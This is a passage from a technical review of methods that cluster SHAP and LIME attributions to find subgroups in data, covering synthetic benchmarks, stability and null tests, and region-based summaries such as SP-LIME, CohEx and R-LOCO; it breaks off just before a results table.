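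LIME mostly picked the features that defined the groups, not the ones that determined the class within a group. This was worst in three of the six groups. By default, LIME draws perturbed samples from a region wide enough to include other groups. When the researchers made the region ten times narrower for a sample from one of those three groups, LIME picked the features that determined the class. The narrower region also helped when boosted trees replaced the random forest, but one of the group-defining features still appeared.

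Zhang and colleagues did not cluster the coefficients, so their test doesn't show whether clustering would have recovered the groups. The splitting features might still have separated some of the groups, but the coefficients would have been misleading about what mattered inside each one. The exact task is also unclear, because the labelling rule as printed gives every sample the same label.

### A shortcut in a small share of images

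A group can also be too rare to notice in an average. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, put a watermark in a random corner of some zebra photographs and trained a neural network to tell zebras from horses. They varied the share of zebra photographs with a watermark to see how common this shortcut had to be before the explanations revealed it.

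In this test, the researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the network's output back through its layers to give each pixel a score. They did not use SHAP or LIME, although their method accepts attributions from either. A second program marked 12 named parts of each picture, such as the eyes, mane and watermark. The researchers averaged the pixel scores within each part, ranked the parts in every picture and averaged the ranks.

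The watermark stood out once about 15% of the zebra pictures in the training data had one. Accuracy was a much weaker warning sign. When 25% of them had one, adding watermarks to the test pictures changed accuracy by only 3.6 percentage points. At the highest shares, the difference reached 50 points, because the network had learned to rely only on the watermark.

However, every test picture that the researchers explained had a watermark. The experiment therefore shows that averages can reveal a shortcut learned from a few training pictures, but it doesn't test whether they can reveal a small group among the pictures being explained. In one example, the average score was 0.0135 for the watermark and 0.0051 for the mane. If only 15% of the pictures had a watermark and the others' watermark scores counted as zero, the watermark's average would fall to 0.0020, well below the mane's.

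Hinns and Martens also describe averaging only over the pictures that contain the part, which avoids this dilution. But this works only if the analyst has asked the program to look for watermarks, so it is better suited to checking a suspicion than to finding an unknown group. Clustering the pixel scores would not need a list of parts, but it would probably produce a separate cluster for each corner, because the same watermark affects different pixels in different pictures.

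### Raw data with only the important features

Schulz et al. and Zheng et al. compared SHAP values with the full set of raw features, most of which were irrelevant in the synthetic data. This comparison unfairly favors SHAP values, because the model was trained on the outcome and learned which features to ignore, while the algorithm that clusters the raw data has no such information.

A fairer comparison would use only the raw features that rank highest in the importance chart, or standardize the raw features and multiply each by its mean absolute attribution. None of these tests included either comparison. For a linear model whose features all have the same shape of distribution, the second option would give the same clusters as SHAP values. If SHAP values gave better clusters than the weighted features, that would therefore show that the individual attributions add information beyond the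 importance chart.

These simple methods would have done very well in several of the tests. In Lin and Fukuyama's data, $x_1$ and $x_2$ had the longest bars. If an analyst took the samples in Class 3, kept only the raw values of these two features and ran k-means with two clusters, the algorithm would split the samples by which feature was larger. The samples with a positive $x_1$ and a negative $x_2$ would all go into one cluster and those with the opposite signs into the other, so the two planted routes would be separated without error.

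An analyst would not have to choose features to separate the groups in Ibrahim and colleagues' data. On a plot of A against B, the two groups fill squares that don't touch, and k-means would put every sample in the right group, while clustering the LIME coefficients misplaced at least 47 of the 2,000 samples in the balanced test. The groups in Chan and colleagues' data don't overlap in the raw features either.

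SHAP values should have an advantage over raw features when an effect has a threshold. In the simulation by Zheng and colleagues, raising $x_{13}$ from 0.4 to 0.6 can make a patient ill, while raising it from 0.6 to 2.6 makes no further difference. For an accurate model, the SHAP values of $x_{13}$ would be similar at 0.6 and 2.6 in otherwise identical patients, even though the raw values are far apart. Selecting or weighting the raw features would not fix this, so this simulation would be a good test for comparing the methods.

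*A model agnostic eXplainable AI based fuzzy framework* (2025), a study of aircraft maintenance, comes closest to such a comparison, although its groups were not planted. It compares clusters of SHAP values and clusters of raw sensor readings with bands of remaining useful life. SHAP values improved the agreement scores by at most 0.03 with 18 sensors and at most 0.01 with five, and the paper concludes that the raw data are good enough with five. These results are consistent with SHAP values helping mainly by removing irrelevant features, but two comparisons on one problem are weak evidence.

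The raw data could also contain groups unrelated to the outcome. *Pan-cancer identification of clinically relevant genomic subtypes using outcome-weighted integrative clustering* simulated patients with two sets of three subtypes, one that differed in survival and one that did not. The remaining features were noise. The paper tested survClust, a clustering method that takes survival into account without computing attributions. The same data would make a good test for SHAP values, because ordinary clustering could find the three subtypes that don't help predict survival. survClust would also be a stronger baseline than ordinary clustering, because it uses the outcome, like the model being explained.

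### Group size, correlation and accuracy

Most of the planted groups were about equally large. Among the simulated designs with stated group sizes, the most uneven was the 75% and 25% split in the test by Ibrahim and colleagues. Small groups are much harder for k-means to find. If 2% of the rows form their own group, and the rows within each group follow a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction, k-means with two clusters will isolate the small group only if the two centres are at least roughly seven standard deviations apart. When they are closer, splitting the large group reduces the total spread within clusters by more. A method that recovers two equal groups perfectly could therefore miss a rare disease subtype.

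Zheng and colleagues drew all their features independently, as did Lin and Fukuyama, which avoids the problems that correlation causes for SHAP. The two features in the balanced test by Ibrahim and colleagues have a correlation of 0.87, because both are low in one group and high in the other. SHAP with the whole dataset as background would often combine A from one group with B from the other. Such points were absent from the network's training data, so its outputs there could be almost anything. The genes and brain measurements used by Schulz and colleagues are presumably correlated too, but it is hard to tell with real data how much this affected the scores.

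The models were also unusually good, with reported accuracies of 89% to 99.95% in the simulations that clustered attributions. The best model that Zheng and colleagues trained on real patients ranked a random patient with delirium above a random patient without it only 74% of the time. A less accurate model may have missed some of the subgroups or learned noise, and clustering its attributions can only recover what it has learned. Anyone planning to use the method on patient data could add noise to the simulated outcomes until the model performs about as badly as it does on real patients, then check whether clustering still finds the planted groups.

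### Data with no groups

A complete test should also include data without any subgroups, to see how often the method finds some anyway. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) reports a related check, although it uses attributions to cluster models rather than samples. When the researchers shuffled the outcome labels, so that the models had nothing real to learn, the procedure still found two clusters on average across 20 runs, so the number of clusters was not evidence of real structure.

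The similarity of the attributions was more informative. The researchers measured it with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of attributions are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated. It was above 0.5 for every pair of models with the real labels, but for only 51% and 67% of pairs in two versions with no real signal.

An analyst could adapt this check to clusters of samples by shuffling the outcomes, retraining the model and clustering the new attributions. If the original clusters are no tighter than the new ones, the analyst has little reason to trust them. If they are tighter, the features probably predict the outcome, but the model may still apply the same rule to every sample.

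To test whether the model applies different rules to different samples, the analyst could fit an additive model to the real data, use it to simulate new outcomes for the same samples and repeat the whole analysis. The simulated outcomes contain no interactions, so no feature changes the effect of another. If the attributions still form equally clear clusters, the original clusters are not evidence of different rules.

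## Whether the groups survive a change of model, method or data

Real data have no planted groups to check a clustering against, but an analyst can change something that shouldn't matter, such as the random seed or the sample of patients, and see whether the same groups come back.

A grouping can pass this test and still be wrong. K-means clustering of the switch model's SHAP values separates above-average from below-average outputs. It would make nearly the same split after every retraining, even though the split is unrelated to the model's two rules. A failure is easier to interpret, because groups that change with the random seed are not a finding about the patients.

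### Different types of model

Lin and Fukuyama trained three types of classifier to label people as cognitively normal, mildly impaired or having Alzheimer's disease. The data came from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, which collects clinical, genetic and brain-imaging records. Lin and Fukuyama also trained the three types of classifier on images of handwritten digits, then plotted all the SHAP values with UMAP.

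| Model | Alzheimer's data: accuracy | Alzheimer's data: SHAP values | Digits: accuracy | Digits: SHAP values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 92% | one cluster per leaf | 80% | one cluster per leaf |
| XGBoost | 93% | separate diagnoses, with many subgroups in each | 96% | clusters by digit |
| Neural network | 91% | a separate normal group, and a continuum from mild impairment to Alzheimer's | 98% | clusters for 5, 7, 8 and 9, and one for all other digits |

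The three models were almost equally accurate on the Alzheimer's data, but an analyst would have reported very different numbers of subgroups depending on which one they trained. The form of each model explains much of this difference. A decision tree applies a limited number of yes-or-no tests, so its attribution matrix has a limited number of distinct rows. XGBoost adds up many trees, which allows far more combinations, and a neural network's output can change smoothly.

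The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the models used data from different sets of people. The network could not handle missing values, so Lin and Fukuyama used only the 737 people with complete records for it, but used 2,422 for the tree models. The network's test set therefore had 222 people instead of 727, and small subgroups are harder to see with fewer points. Training all three models on the same 737 people would show how much of the difference comes from the type of model.

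People in the same XGBoost cluster stayed close together in the network's SHAP values, although the gaps between clusters disappeared. The match between cluster averages and diagnoses held for all three models, but it is weak evidence for subgroups because any accurate model gives people with different diagnoses different scores.

One split within a diagnosis also reappeared in a new analysis. Two clusters of Alzheimer's patients differed in how much the interview-based dementia rating and the short cognitive test contributed to the diagnosis. In one cluster, the average contribution was 0.97 for the rating and 0.31 for the test; in the other, it was 0.58 for the rating and 0.84 for the test. Lin and Fukuyama's earlier analysis had found a similar pair, with the rating dominating in one cluster and the test in the other.

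On the digits, the most accurate model had the most poorly separated clusters, so poor separation does not mean that a model is poor. Lin and Fukuyama's explanation is that the same pen stroke falls on different pixels in different images. XGBoost's trees test fixed pixels, which may be why its attributions lined up better. Estimation error could also have contributed, because software can calculate SHAP values exactly for trees but usually has to estimate them by sampling for networks, and each image had 784 pixels.

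### Retraining the same type of model

Zheng and colleagues studied 3,118 intensive-care patients aged 65 or over, with 587 features each. Their best model of delirium after surgery used gradient boosting, which builds trees one after another to correct earlier errors. The model's AUROC was 0.743, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They clustered the model's SHAP values into four groups, choosing the number using quantitative measures and physicians' advice. Besides the group with dementia, they describe one in which low counts of a type of white blood cell raised the predicted risk, and another in which breathing rate and blood pressure mattered more.

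To test stability, they trained the model ten times with different random seeds and data splits, and clustered the SHAP values into four groups each time. They then matched the cluster labels of the other nine models to those of the best one to maximize the overlap. The median overlap was above 88%.

This figure includes agreement by chance, which depends on the sizes of the clusters. Two unrelated groupings with four equal clusters each overlap by about 25%, but the overlap rises to about 73% if, in both groupings, one cluster contains 85% of the patients and the other three are equal in size. For equal clusters with evenly spread errors, an overlap of 88% corresponds to an adjusted Rand index of about 0.71.

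The result makes it unlikely that the four groups depend on a particular seed or split. It is weaker evidence about other choices, because the type of model, the clustering algorithm and the number of clusters stayed the same. A random forest was nearly as accurate (0.724), so clustering its SHAP values would have been a good next test. Agreement also doesn't show that the groups are different kinds of delirium. The dementia cluster, for example, would reappear whenever dementia has a large effect in the retrained model.

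The groups were less distinct when Zheng and colleagues trained models on data from only the earlier stages of the hospital stay. The group with breathing and blood pressure problems was already visible with data from before surgery. The other two were scattered at first and separated only as later data was added. This is surprising for the dementia group, because doctors would often know about dementia before the operation.

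Attributions can change far more than this between retrained models. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* reconstructed a published method for predicting whether a tumour resists radiation, using 915 tumours and 22,835 genes. The study retrained the model on 20 resamples of the patients. The average AUROC was 0.813, higher than in the delirium study, but any two models shared only about nine of their 50 most important genes.

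The study then checked whether this happened because each model explained different patients. It compared gene lists using the Jaccard index, the number of genes on both lists divided by the number on either. Lists from one model on two separate sets of 40 patients scored 0.887 on average, while lists from two models on the same 40 patients scored 0.108, so the disagreement came from the models. Clusters of patients might still survive a change of model if the interchangeable genes are close copies, because either copy would pick out the same patients, but the study did not test this.

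### SHAP compared with LIME

The main experiment in the gene-panel study clustered models instead of patients. The task was to distinguish 9,186 tumour samples from 727 normal ones using 1,000 genes. For each of 100 random splits of the data, the study fitted 100 logistic regressions that differed only in how strongly they penalized large weights. Their average accuracy was 98.4%. Within each split, the study computed attributions for the same 200 patients under every model and averaged each gene's signed attributions across those patients. K-means then grouped the models into regions based on these averages.

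LIME gave two regions in every split. SHAP gave two in 19 splits, three in 56 and four or more in 25. The methods agreed on the region of 72.1% of models. Some disagreement was unavoidable, because two regions cannot exactly match three or more. But two unrelated groupings that each divide the models about 32% to 68%, as LIME's regions did, would agree on about 56% by chance. Both methods also placed a boundary at nearly the same penalty strength, which is better evidence that they detected the same change.

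Grouping the models by their predicted probabilities instead gave a single group in 97 of the 100 splits. The adjusted Rand index between this grouping and the regions was 0.011 for LIME and 0.014 for SHAP. The index is always 0 when one of the groupings has only one group, so these low scores mostly reflect the lack of groups in the predictions rather than strong disagreement.

Models from different LIME regions disagreed about a patient 2.7 times as often as models from the same region, although they still agreed on 99% of predictions. The attributions therefore showed a difference between models that was barely visible in the predictions. However, the rows changed smoothly as the penalty weakened, and k-means split this gradual sequence near the middle.

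A separate test varied only the random seed of a neural network. LIME found one group of networks in every split, but in 79 splits SHAP found a second group, containing two to seven of the 100 networks. Some networks' SHAP values pointed in almost exactly the opposite direction from the others'. The two methods may have differed because they explained different outputs. SHAP explained the network's score for one class, while LIME explained the predicted probability, which depends only on the difference between the two classes' scores. If training adds the same quantity to both scores, the SHAP values change but the predictions don't.

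### Resampling, restricting and simplifying

The migraine study, *Explainable machine learning reveals threshold associations and distinct phenotypes*, used a wider set of checks. The researchers trained XGBoost to predict the volume of white matter hyperintensities, bright patches on brain scans that can indicate damage to small blood vessels, in 171 women. They clustered the SHAP values of ten features with k-means and named the three clusters after the features that raised the predicted volume:

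- age-dominant (16 women)
- cumulative risk, from both age and migraine (59 women)
- migraine-dominant (96 women).

The researchers first ran a bootstrap check. They drew 1,000 random resamples of the women, clustered each one and used the Jaccard index to measure how well each original cluster reappeared. The scores were 0.64 for the age-dominant cluster, 0.77 for the cumulative-risk cluster and 0.58 for the migraine-dominant cluster. Under a common rule of thumb, clusters above 0.75 are stable and those below 0.6 should not be trusted. By this rule, only the cumulative-risk cluster was stable, and the migraine-dominant cluster, the largest of the three, was not reliable.

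To test whether the clusters merely divided the women by age, the researchers also clustered the SHAP values of the 87 women aged 38 to 60 separately. The result closely matched the original clusters (adjusted Rand index 0.92), so age alone probably doesn't explain them. Predicted volume still might, because the average measured volume was 0.59 mL in the age-dominant cluster, 0.85 mL in the migraine-dominant cluster and 2.36 mL in the cumulative-risk cluster. Repeating the clustering within a narrow band of predicted volumes would test this.

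As a third check, the researchers clustered the raw values of age, attack frequency, attack duration and pain intensity. These clusters had an adjusted Rand index of 0.07 with the SHAP clusters. Dividing the women at the median age and median migraine severity produced groups that matched the SHAP clusters more closely, with an index of 0.29. These low scores show that the SHAP clusters differ from the simpler groupings, but not that they are more useful. The comparison would also have been fairer with all ten features, because the raw clustering left out six, including household income, the second most important in the model.

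These checks don't test whether the model is accurate, so a stable cluster can still describe a model that misses most of what determines the outcome. The model explained 22% of the variation in volume when tested on women left out of training, and 10% when the researchers also repeated the feature selection inside each training set.

A bootstrap can also give a high score when there are no gaps between the clusters, because k-means can divide a continuous cloud of points in almost the same place every time. Schulte-Althoff and colleagues clustered resamples of their hospital patients and tested the results on the patients left out of each resample. The average adjusted Rand index was 0.856, even though their nine clusters overlap heavily.

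Their rule assigns a new patient to the nearest cluster unless the patient is farther from its centre than about 90% of the cluster's original members. In the test data, it assigned 93% of the patients whom the model flagged and left the rest without a cluster.

### UMAP, background data and the number of clusters

An analyst can check whether a gap on a UMAP plot is real by repeating UMAP with different seeds and settings. A gap that appears in only some of the plots is probably false. UMAP can create similar false gaps repeatedly, so the analyst should also look for the gap in the full rows of attributions.

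The effect of the background data depends on whether the model has interactions. In an additive model, the SHAP value of feature $j$ is $f_j(x_j)$ minus the average of $f_j$ over the background. A new background shifts every SHAP value for that feature by the same constant, so the distances between rows stay the same, and so do any clusters that depend only on those distances. Both can change if absolute values are taken before the distances are computed.

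If the model has interactions, the background can change the distances. Suppose again that the background for the switch model contains only samples with positive $s$. Samples with positive $s$ then have SHAP values of zero for $x_1$, $x_2$ and $s$. For a sample with negative $s$, the SHAP value of each of $x_1$ to $x_4$ is half the feature's value, and that of $s$ is $(x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - x_4)/2$. The groups now look quite different, although the model hasn't changed. Comparing backgrounds is therefore also a simple check, because a model cannot be additive if its exact SHAP values give different distances between rows against different backgrounds.

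In the gene-panel study, the background could matter even though logistic regression is additive on the scale that SHAP explained. There, a gene's average SHAP value is

$$\bar\phi_j = w_j\,(m_j - b_j),$$

where $w_j$ is its weight, $m_j$ its average in the 200 explained patients and $b_j$ its average in the background. If the two averages happen to be equal, the gene gets a score of zero from every model, however large its weight. The study used a single background of 100 patients in each split, so the regions might have been different with another background.

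The number of clusters is the hardest of these choices to justify, because data can get a good silhouette score without containing separate groups. If points fill a line evenly and k-means cuts it in half, the average silhouette score is about 0.63, even though the line has no gap. In the gene-panel study, the silhouette scores for SHAP were 0.665, 0.662 and 0.651 for three, four and five regions. Such similar scores fit a continuous path better than a definite number of groups.

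A small simulation in the same study shows that the number of regions can be misleading. Two features were interchangeable copies of one signal, and the models divided the credit between them in different proportions. The procedure reported five regions, in which the first copy received 98%, 74%, 49%, 32% and 5% of the credit. These regions were arbitrary sections of a continuous range rather than distinct ways of making the prediction.

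Schulte-Althoff and colleagues chose nine clusters but also tried other numbers. Seven clusters were more stable than nine, and eight separated the outcomes about as well as nine. Some scores kept improving as the number of clusters rose, but with 11 or more, several clusters each contained less than 5% of patients. When no number is clearly best, an analyst can report which groups stay together across a range of numbers.

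### Testing against data without subgroups

Even a stable clustering needs a null test, a comparison with data that lack the structure in question. The two checks suggested earlier, with shuffled outcomes and with outcomes simulated from an additive model, can both follow the same four steps:

1. Choose a measure of how clear the clusters are, such as the silhouette score, before looking at the results.
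2. Keep the features as they are but replace the outcomes with null outcomes.
3. Retrain the model, compute the attributions and cluster them exactly as before, including the choice of the number of clusters.
4. Repeat this 99 times and count how often the null data score at least as high as the real data.

If this happens at most four times, the real clusters are unusually clear at the conventional 5% level. The interpretation of this result depends on how the analyst generated the null outcomes.

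| Null outcomes | What the null data keep | What clearer clusters in the real data suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Real outcomes, shuffled among the samples | the features, including any natural clumps | the clusters depend on a real link between features and outcome |
| Outcomes simulated from an additive model | the features and their separate effects | the additive model misses something, possibly an interaction |

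For a yes-or-no outcome, the analyst can fit an additive model and draw each new outcome at random with the probability the model predicts. For a measured outcome such as volume, the analyst can add randomly chosen prediction errors to the additive model's predictions.

*Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* repeated its analysis with shuffled outcomes, although its clusters were groups of models. Accuracy fell to 90.6%, below the 93.1% from calling every sample a tumour, so the models had learned nothing useful. The procedure still found two clusters of them on average.

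Shuffling the outcomes and retraining the model can be too easy a test for clusters of patients. The retrained model may give everyone nearly the same prediction, so its attributions would be close to zero and leave little to cluster. Almost any real signal could then look impressive by comparison.

The additive test is harder to pass, because additive models can produce clear clusters. One example is the model $f = 2b + x$, where $b$ is +1 or −1 with equal chance and $x$ is an independent standard normal variable. Its SHAP values form two clusters, one for each value of $b$, with an average silhouette score of about 0.74, compared with 0.271 in the migraine study.

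The migraine study would be a good candidate for the additive test because its model was close to additive. The strongest interactions measured between pairs of features were at most 14% as large as the bigger of the two main effects. Outcomes simulated from an additive model would therefore probably produce similar clusters. The three clusters may still usefully describe which risk factors each woman has, but they are not evidence that migraine affects the brain differently in each group.

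## Summaries built from local surrogate models and from regions

A LIME explanation is a fitted linear model, so it can also predict the original model's output on other samples. SHAP values can't, because they only divide up a single prediction. In the switch model, LIME with a narrow kernel fits $x_1 + x_2$ at a sample with negative $s$. That local model is exact for every other sample with negative $s$ and usually wrong when $s$ is positive. An analyst can therefore group samples by which local model predicts them well, instead of comparing their attribution scores.

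### Choosing samples and averaging weights

Ribeiro and colleagues did not use the local models this way when they introduced LIME. Their method for summarizing a dataset, SP-LIME (short for submodular pick), uses only the weights, to choose a few explanations for a person to read. Let $W_{ij}$ be the absolute weight of feature $j$ in the explanation of sample $i$. The importance of a feature and the coverage of a set of samples $S$ are

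$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}}, \qquad c(S) = \sum_{j \text{ covered by } S} I_j,$$

where $S$ covers a feature if at least one sample in $S$ has a nonzero weight for it. SP-LIME starts with no samples and repeatedly adds the one that raises the coverage most.

If every explanation in the switch model used only the two correct features, SP-LIME would pick one sample from each side of the switch, which is ideal. But a sample close to $s = 0$ has perturbed neighbours on both sides, so its explanation gives weight to all the features. SP-LIME would pick that sample first because it covers the most features, even though its local model matches the rule on neither side. In the product model, any one sample covers both features, so a second sample with the opposite slopes would add no coverage.

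The importance score $I_j$ has a separate problem, which van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, studied on text. It adds up weights over samples, so it favours common words. A word with weight 0.01 in 900 documents scores 3, while a word with weight 0.5 in ten documents scores only 2.2. They compared it with two alternatives:

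- the average absolute weight over the documents where the word has a nonzero weight
- $I_j$ multiplied by a homogeneity factor, which is 1 for the words whose weights are most concentrated in one predicted class and 0 for those whose weights are most spread out.

The homogeneity factor uses entropy to measure how evenly a word's importance is spread across classes. If $p_{cj}$ is the share of word $j$'s importance that comes from documents in class $c$, the entropy is $H_j = -\sum_c p_{cj}\log p_{cj}$, and the factor is $1 - (H_j - H_{\min})/(H_{\max} - H_{\min})$.

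Van der Linden and colleagues tested the three rankings by removing words from each document in order of global importance and measuring how far the probability of the predicted class fell. They used a sentiment classifier for 3,000 sentences and a topic classifier for about 20,000 newsgroup posts in 20 classes. Removing words in the order of $I_j$ lowered the probability only slightly more than removing them at random, and no more for the first few words. The simple average and the homogeneity-weighted score both did clearly better. The simple average was slightly ahead on sentiment, and the homogeneity-weighted score was ahead on the newsgroups, where a word can matter for one topic and not for the other 19.

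This shows that the choice of average matters, but all three summaries give one number per feature. With exact slopes, the average over nonzero weights in the switch model is 1 for each of $x_1$ to $x_4$, which doesn't show that the model uses them in pairs. The homogeneity factor can recover some group structure, but only for groups the analyst already has labels for.

### Keeping several local models

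*Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations*, published in 2020 by Natesan Ramamurthy, Vinzamuri and colleagues, merges local models step by step into a tree. Each sample $x_i$ has its own coefficients $\theta_i$, and the method fits all of them together by minimizing

$$\sum_i\Bigl[\sum_{z \in N_i}\psi(x_i,z)\bigl(f(z)-z^\top\theta_i\bigr)^2+\alpha_i\lVert\theta_i\rVert_1\Bigr]+\beta\sum_{i<j}w_{ij}\lVert\theta_i-\theta_j\rVert_2.$$

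The bracketed part is the ordinary LIME objective, with perturbed samples $N_i$, distance weights $\psi$ and a penalty on long explanations. The last term penalizes differences between the explanations of linked samples. When $\beta = 0$, each sample has its own explanation. As $\beta$ grows, the explanations of linked samples merge, until one explanation remains for the whole dataset.

The groups depend heavily on the links $w_{ij}$ between samples. In their comparisons on public datasets, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues sorted the samples by predicted output and linked each one only to its neighbours in that order. The algorithm merges only linked samples, so every group it can form is a run of consecutive samples in that order. In the switch model, both rules produce the same range of outputs, so no such group can isolate one rule.

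This also affects how to read their user study, in which 30 data scientists used explanations of four groups of loan applicants to guess a classifier's predicted repayment probabilities. The mean squared error was 0.033 with the multilevel tree, 0.110 with SP-LIME, and 0.109 with a third method that clustered finished LIME explanations. Groups that are bands of predicted score make the score easier to guess, but the paper describes the same links for the third method, so the bands don't explain the tree's advantage over it. Fitting a new model to each group, instead of taking the median of the finished explanations, may have helped.

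An engineer also used the method on records from 2,500 oil wells. Two of the groups contained the same type of pump from different manufacturers, which the engineer found meaningful. When the engineer supplied links based on four known groups of manufacturers, the tree reproduced those groups exactly. This shows that the method can use such information, but not that it can discover the groups without it.

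Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *EXPLAINREDUCE*, take more advantage of the fact that local models can predict. They apply every local model to every sample and record the errors. A set $S$ of local models covers a sample if at least one of them predicts the complex model's output to within a tolerance $\varepsilon$:

$$C(S,\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\,\Bigl|\bigl\{j : \min_{i\in S}\ell\bigl(g_i(x_j),f(x_j)\bigr)\le\varepsilon\bigr\}\Bigr|.$$

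Here $g_i$ is a local model and $\ell$ is the error. The analyst chooses how many models to keep and whether to maximize coverage, minimize the average error of the best model for each sample, or balance the two. An algorithm then repeatedly adds the model that most improves the chosen objective. The selected set is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible coverage, and it came much closer in small tests where the researchers could compute the best set exactly.

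In the switch model with a tolerance of 0.5, the best single linear model for the whole dataset, $(x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4)/2$, covers 38% of samples. The local model $x_1 + x_2$ covers 60%, which includes all the samples with negative $s$ and, by chance, a fifth of the others. Adding $x_3 + x_4$ as a second local model brings coverage to 100%, and assigning each sample to the model with the smaller error recovers the two groups.

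LIME also provides information about the product model that SHAP doesn't. The LIME slopes at $(1, 1)$ give the local model $x_1 + x_2 - 1$, which is right for three of the four combinations but predicts −3 instead of 1 at $(-1, -1)$. A second local model is therefore needed, and at least one feature's slope must have the opposite sign in it. However, the groups aren't unique, because any two of the four local models are enough to predict all four combinations correctly.

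A small set of local models doesn't prove that there are groups. If $f(x) = x^2$ and $x$ lies between −1 and 1, five tangent lines can approximate $f$ to within 0.04 over the whole range, and ten can do so to within 0.01. The number of lines depends on the tolerance, and the boundaries between them are arbitrary.

Seppäläinen and colleagues tested their method on simulated data with four clusters, each with its own random linear rule. They used SmoothGrad, which averages gradients near a sample, instead of LIME. In their plots, the method assigns most held-out samples to the right rule, and the chosen coefficients are close to the true ones, but they report no score. The four groups also formed clusters in the raw features, so they were easier to find than the two sides of the switch model.

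### Local models fitted to similar predictions

Craig, Huang and Panigrahi (2026), in *Interpretable AI with local distillation*, fit local linear models that make the predictions themselves. A complex model, called the teacher, guides the fit. For a new sample $x^*$, the coefficients $b$ minimize

$$\tfrac12\sum_j S_j\,(y_j-x_j^\top b)^2+\frac{\mu}{2\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}}\bigl(t(x^*)-x^{*\top}b\bigr)^2+\lambda\lVert b\rVert_1.$$

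The first term fits the real outcomes $y_j$ in the training data, with larger weights $S_j$ for samples whose teacher predictions are close to $t(x^*)$. The second term pulls the local prediction towards the teacher's. The strength of the pull depends on the effective number of training samples, $n_{\text{eff}}$, and on $\mu$, the error of an ordinary linear model divided by the teacher's error. The third term sets many coefficients to zero.

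To find groups, Craig and colleagues add random noise to this fitting problem and solve it 100 times for each sample. They cluster the coefficients from each round with k-means and count how often each pair of samples lands in the same cluster. They then use these counts to cluster the samples into final groups, so a split that appears in only a few rounds has little influence.

They applied this to 157 cars, with TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables, as the teacher. The cars fell into three groups, and the number of cylinders was useful for predicting fuel economy among the least efficient cars and engine displacement among the most efficient. They also predicted the activity of the gene BRCA1 in breast tumours from 17,322 other genes. The median local model used 94 genes, but typically only 15 remained in over 90% of the noisy refits. The 215 test patients formed five clusters, and two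 genes that an ordinary linear model ignored were each important mainly in one cluster.

Craig and colleagues ran simulations with no planted groups. The outcome was $x_1 + x_2 + (2 + x_1 - x_2)x_3$ plus noise, so the true slopes changed gradually and were $1 + x_3$ for $x_1$, $1 - x_3$ for $x_2$ and $2 + x_1 - x_2$ for $x_3$. Across different sample sizes and noise levels, the average correlation between fitted and true slopes was 0.63 to 0.79 for $x_1$ and $x_2$, but only 0.14 to 0.34 for $x_3$. They explain that samples with very different values of $x_1 - x_2$ can have similar predictions, so each local model averages over them.

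The switch model would cause the same problem. At any output, half of the samples follow each rule, and the weights don't separate the two halves. The local models would therefore mostly blend the two rules, however many times the analyst refits them. The method suits cases where effects change with the predicted outcome, as they may for fuel economy, but its clusters will tend to follow that outcome too.

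### Recomputing attributions inside a region

An analyst who knows the groups can get better SHAP values by using only one group as background data. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CohEx*, try to find the groups, which they call cohorts, and the right backgrounds together. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Pick a few samples as centres and assign every sample to the nearest one.
2. Recompute the attributions in each cohort, using only its members as background data.
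3. Add or remove centres to make the attributions within each cohort more alike.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the result stops improving, then start again from new random centres and keep the best result.

The objective to minimize is mainly the average squared distance between a sample's attributions and its cohort's average, plus a penalty if the number of cohorts exceeds a chosen target. Distance to a centre is measured on the raw features, so each cohort occupies its own region.

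Meng and colleagues simulated patients with two features, age and the share of relatives with a disease, and used a two-level decision tree to predict who is ill. They expected three cohorts: young patients with a strong family history, for whom both features matter; young and middle-aged patients with a weak family history, for whom only age matters; and older patients, for whom neither matters. Using LIME, CohEx was the only one of six methods to find a region where family history mattered more than age.

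They also replaced some of the model's outputs outside each cohort with random ones and measured how much the cohort's explanation changed. The squared change was 0.005 for CohEx and between 0.016 and 0.101 for the other methods. But CohEx's cohorts were unstable across repeated runs on the same data, with an average adjusted Rand index of 0.41, compared with 0.37 to 0.54 for the other methods. With SHAP, CohEx scored 0.39, while two simpler methods returned the same cohorts every time.

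Recomputing SHAP values can make the right cohorts look worse. In the switch model, the signed SHAP values in a cohort average zero when the cohort is also the background, so the quantity to minimize is the average sum of squared attributions. With a single cohort, this is 1.5. Splitting on $s$ raises it to 2, because the two features in use now get their full values, while splitting on the sign of $x_1$ lowers it to 1.42. If the signs are ignored, splitting on $s$ still raises the quantity, from 0.70 to 0.73.

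LIME slopes avoid this problem because they are the same for nearly every sample on one side of the switch. Splitting on $s$ therefore reduces the quantity from 1 to almost 0, so CohEx should work better with slopes than with SHAP values in models like this one. The boundary would still usually be slightly tilted, because the centres are real samples that also differ in features other than $s$.

### Clustering by the loss of accuracy

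Amoukou and Brunel, who criticized SHAP for crediting features that the model doesn't use at a sample, propose clustering a different set of scores. Their method, R-LOCO (Regional Leave Out COvariates), has four steps:

1. Train one model on all the features and another without each feature in turn.
2. For every sample, record how much the squared error rises when each feature is missing.
3. Cluster the samples by these increases.
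4. Average the increases within each cluster, and use the averages to explain all its members.

In the switch model, a sample with negative $s$ has increases of $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ for the two features in use, zero for the unused features $x_3$ and $x_4$, and $(x_1+x_2-x_3-x_4)^2/4$ for $s$. The increases average $(1,1,0,0,1)$ in this group and $(0,0,1,1,1)$ in the other, whereas the average signed SHAP values are the same in both. Assigning each sample to the group whose average increases are nearer to its own would give the right group every time.

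However, k-means may not find those averages. Splitting the samples into the true groups accounts for 1 unit of the total spread, while separating those with a large increase for $s$ from the rest accounts for at least 1.3, because squares of normal variables have long tails. The tails are shorter when features are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and Amoukou and Brunel got good results with k-means in that case.

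They compared the methods on three simulated models. The first is the switch model with evenly spread features. The second switches between two sums with nonlinear terms, such as $x_1 + x_2^2 + \sqrt{|x_3|}$. The third uses two switches to select products of features, which gives four regions. The table shows how many of the top-ranked features the model used at each sample.

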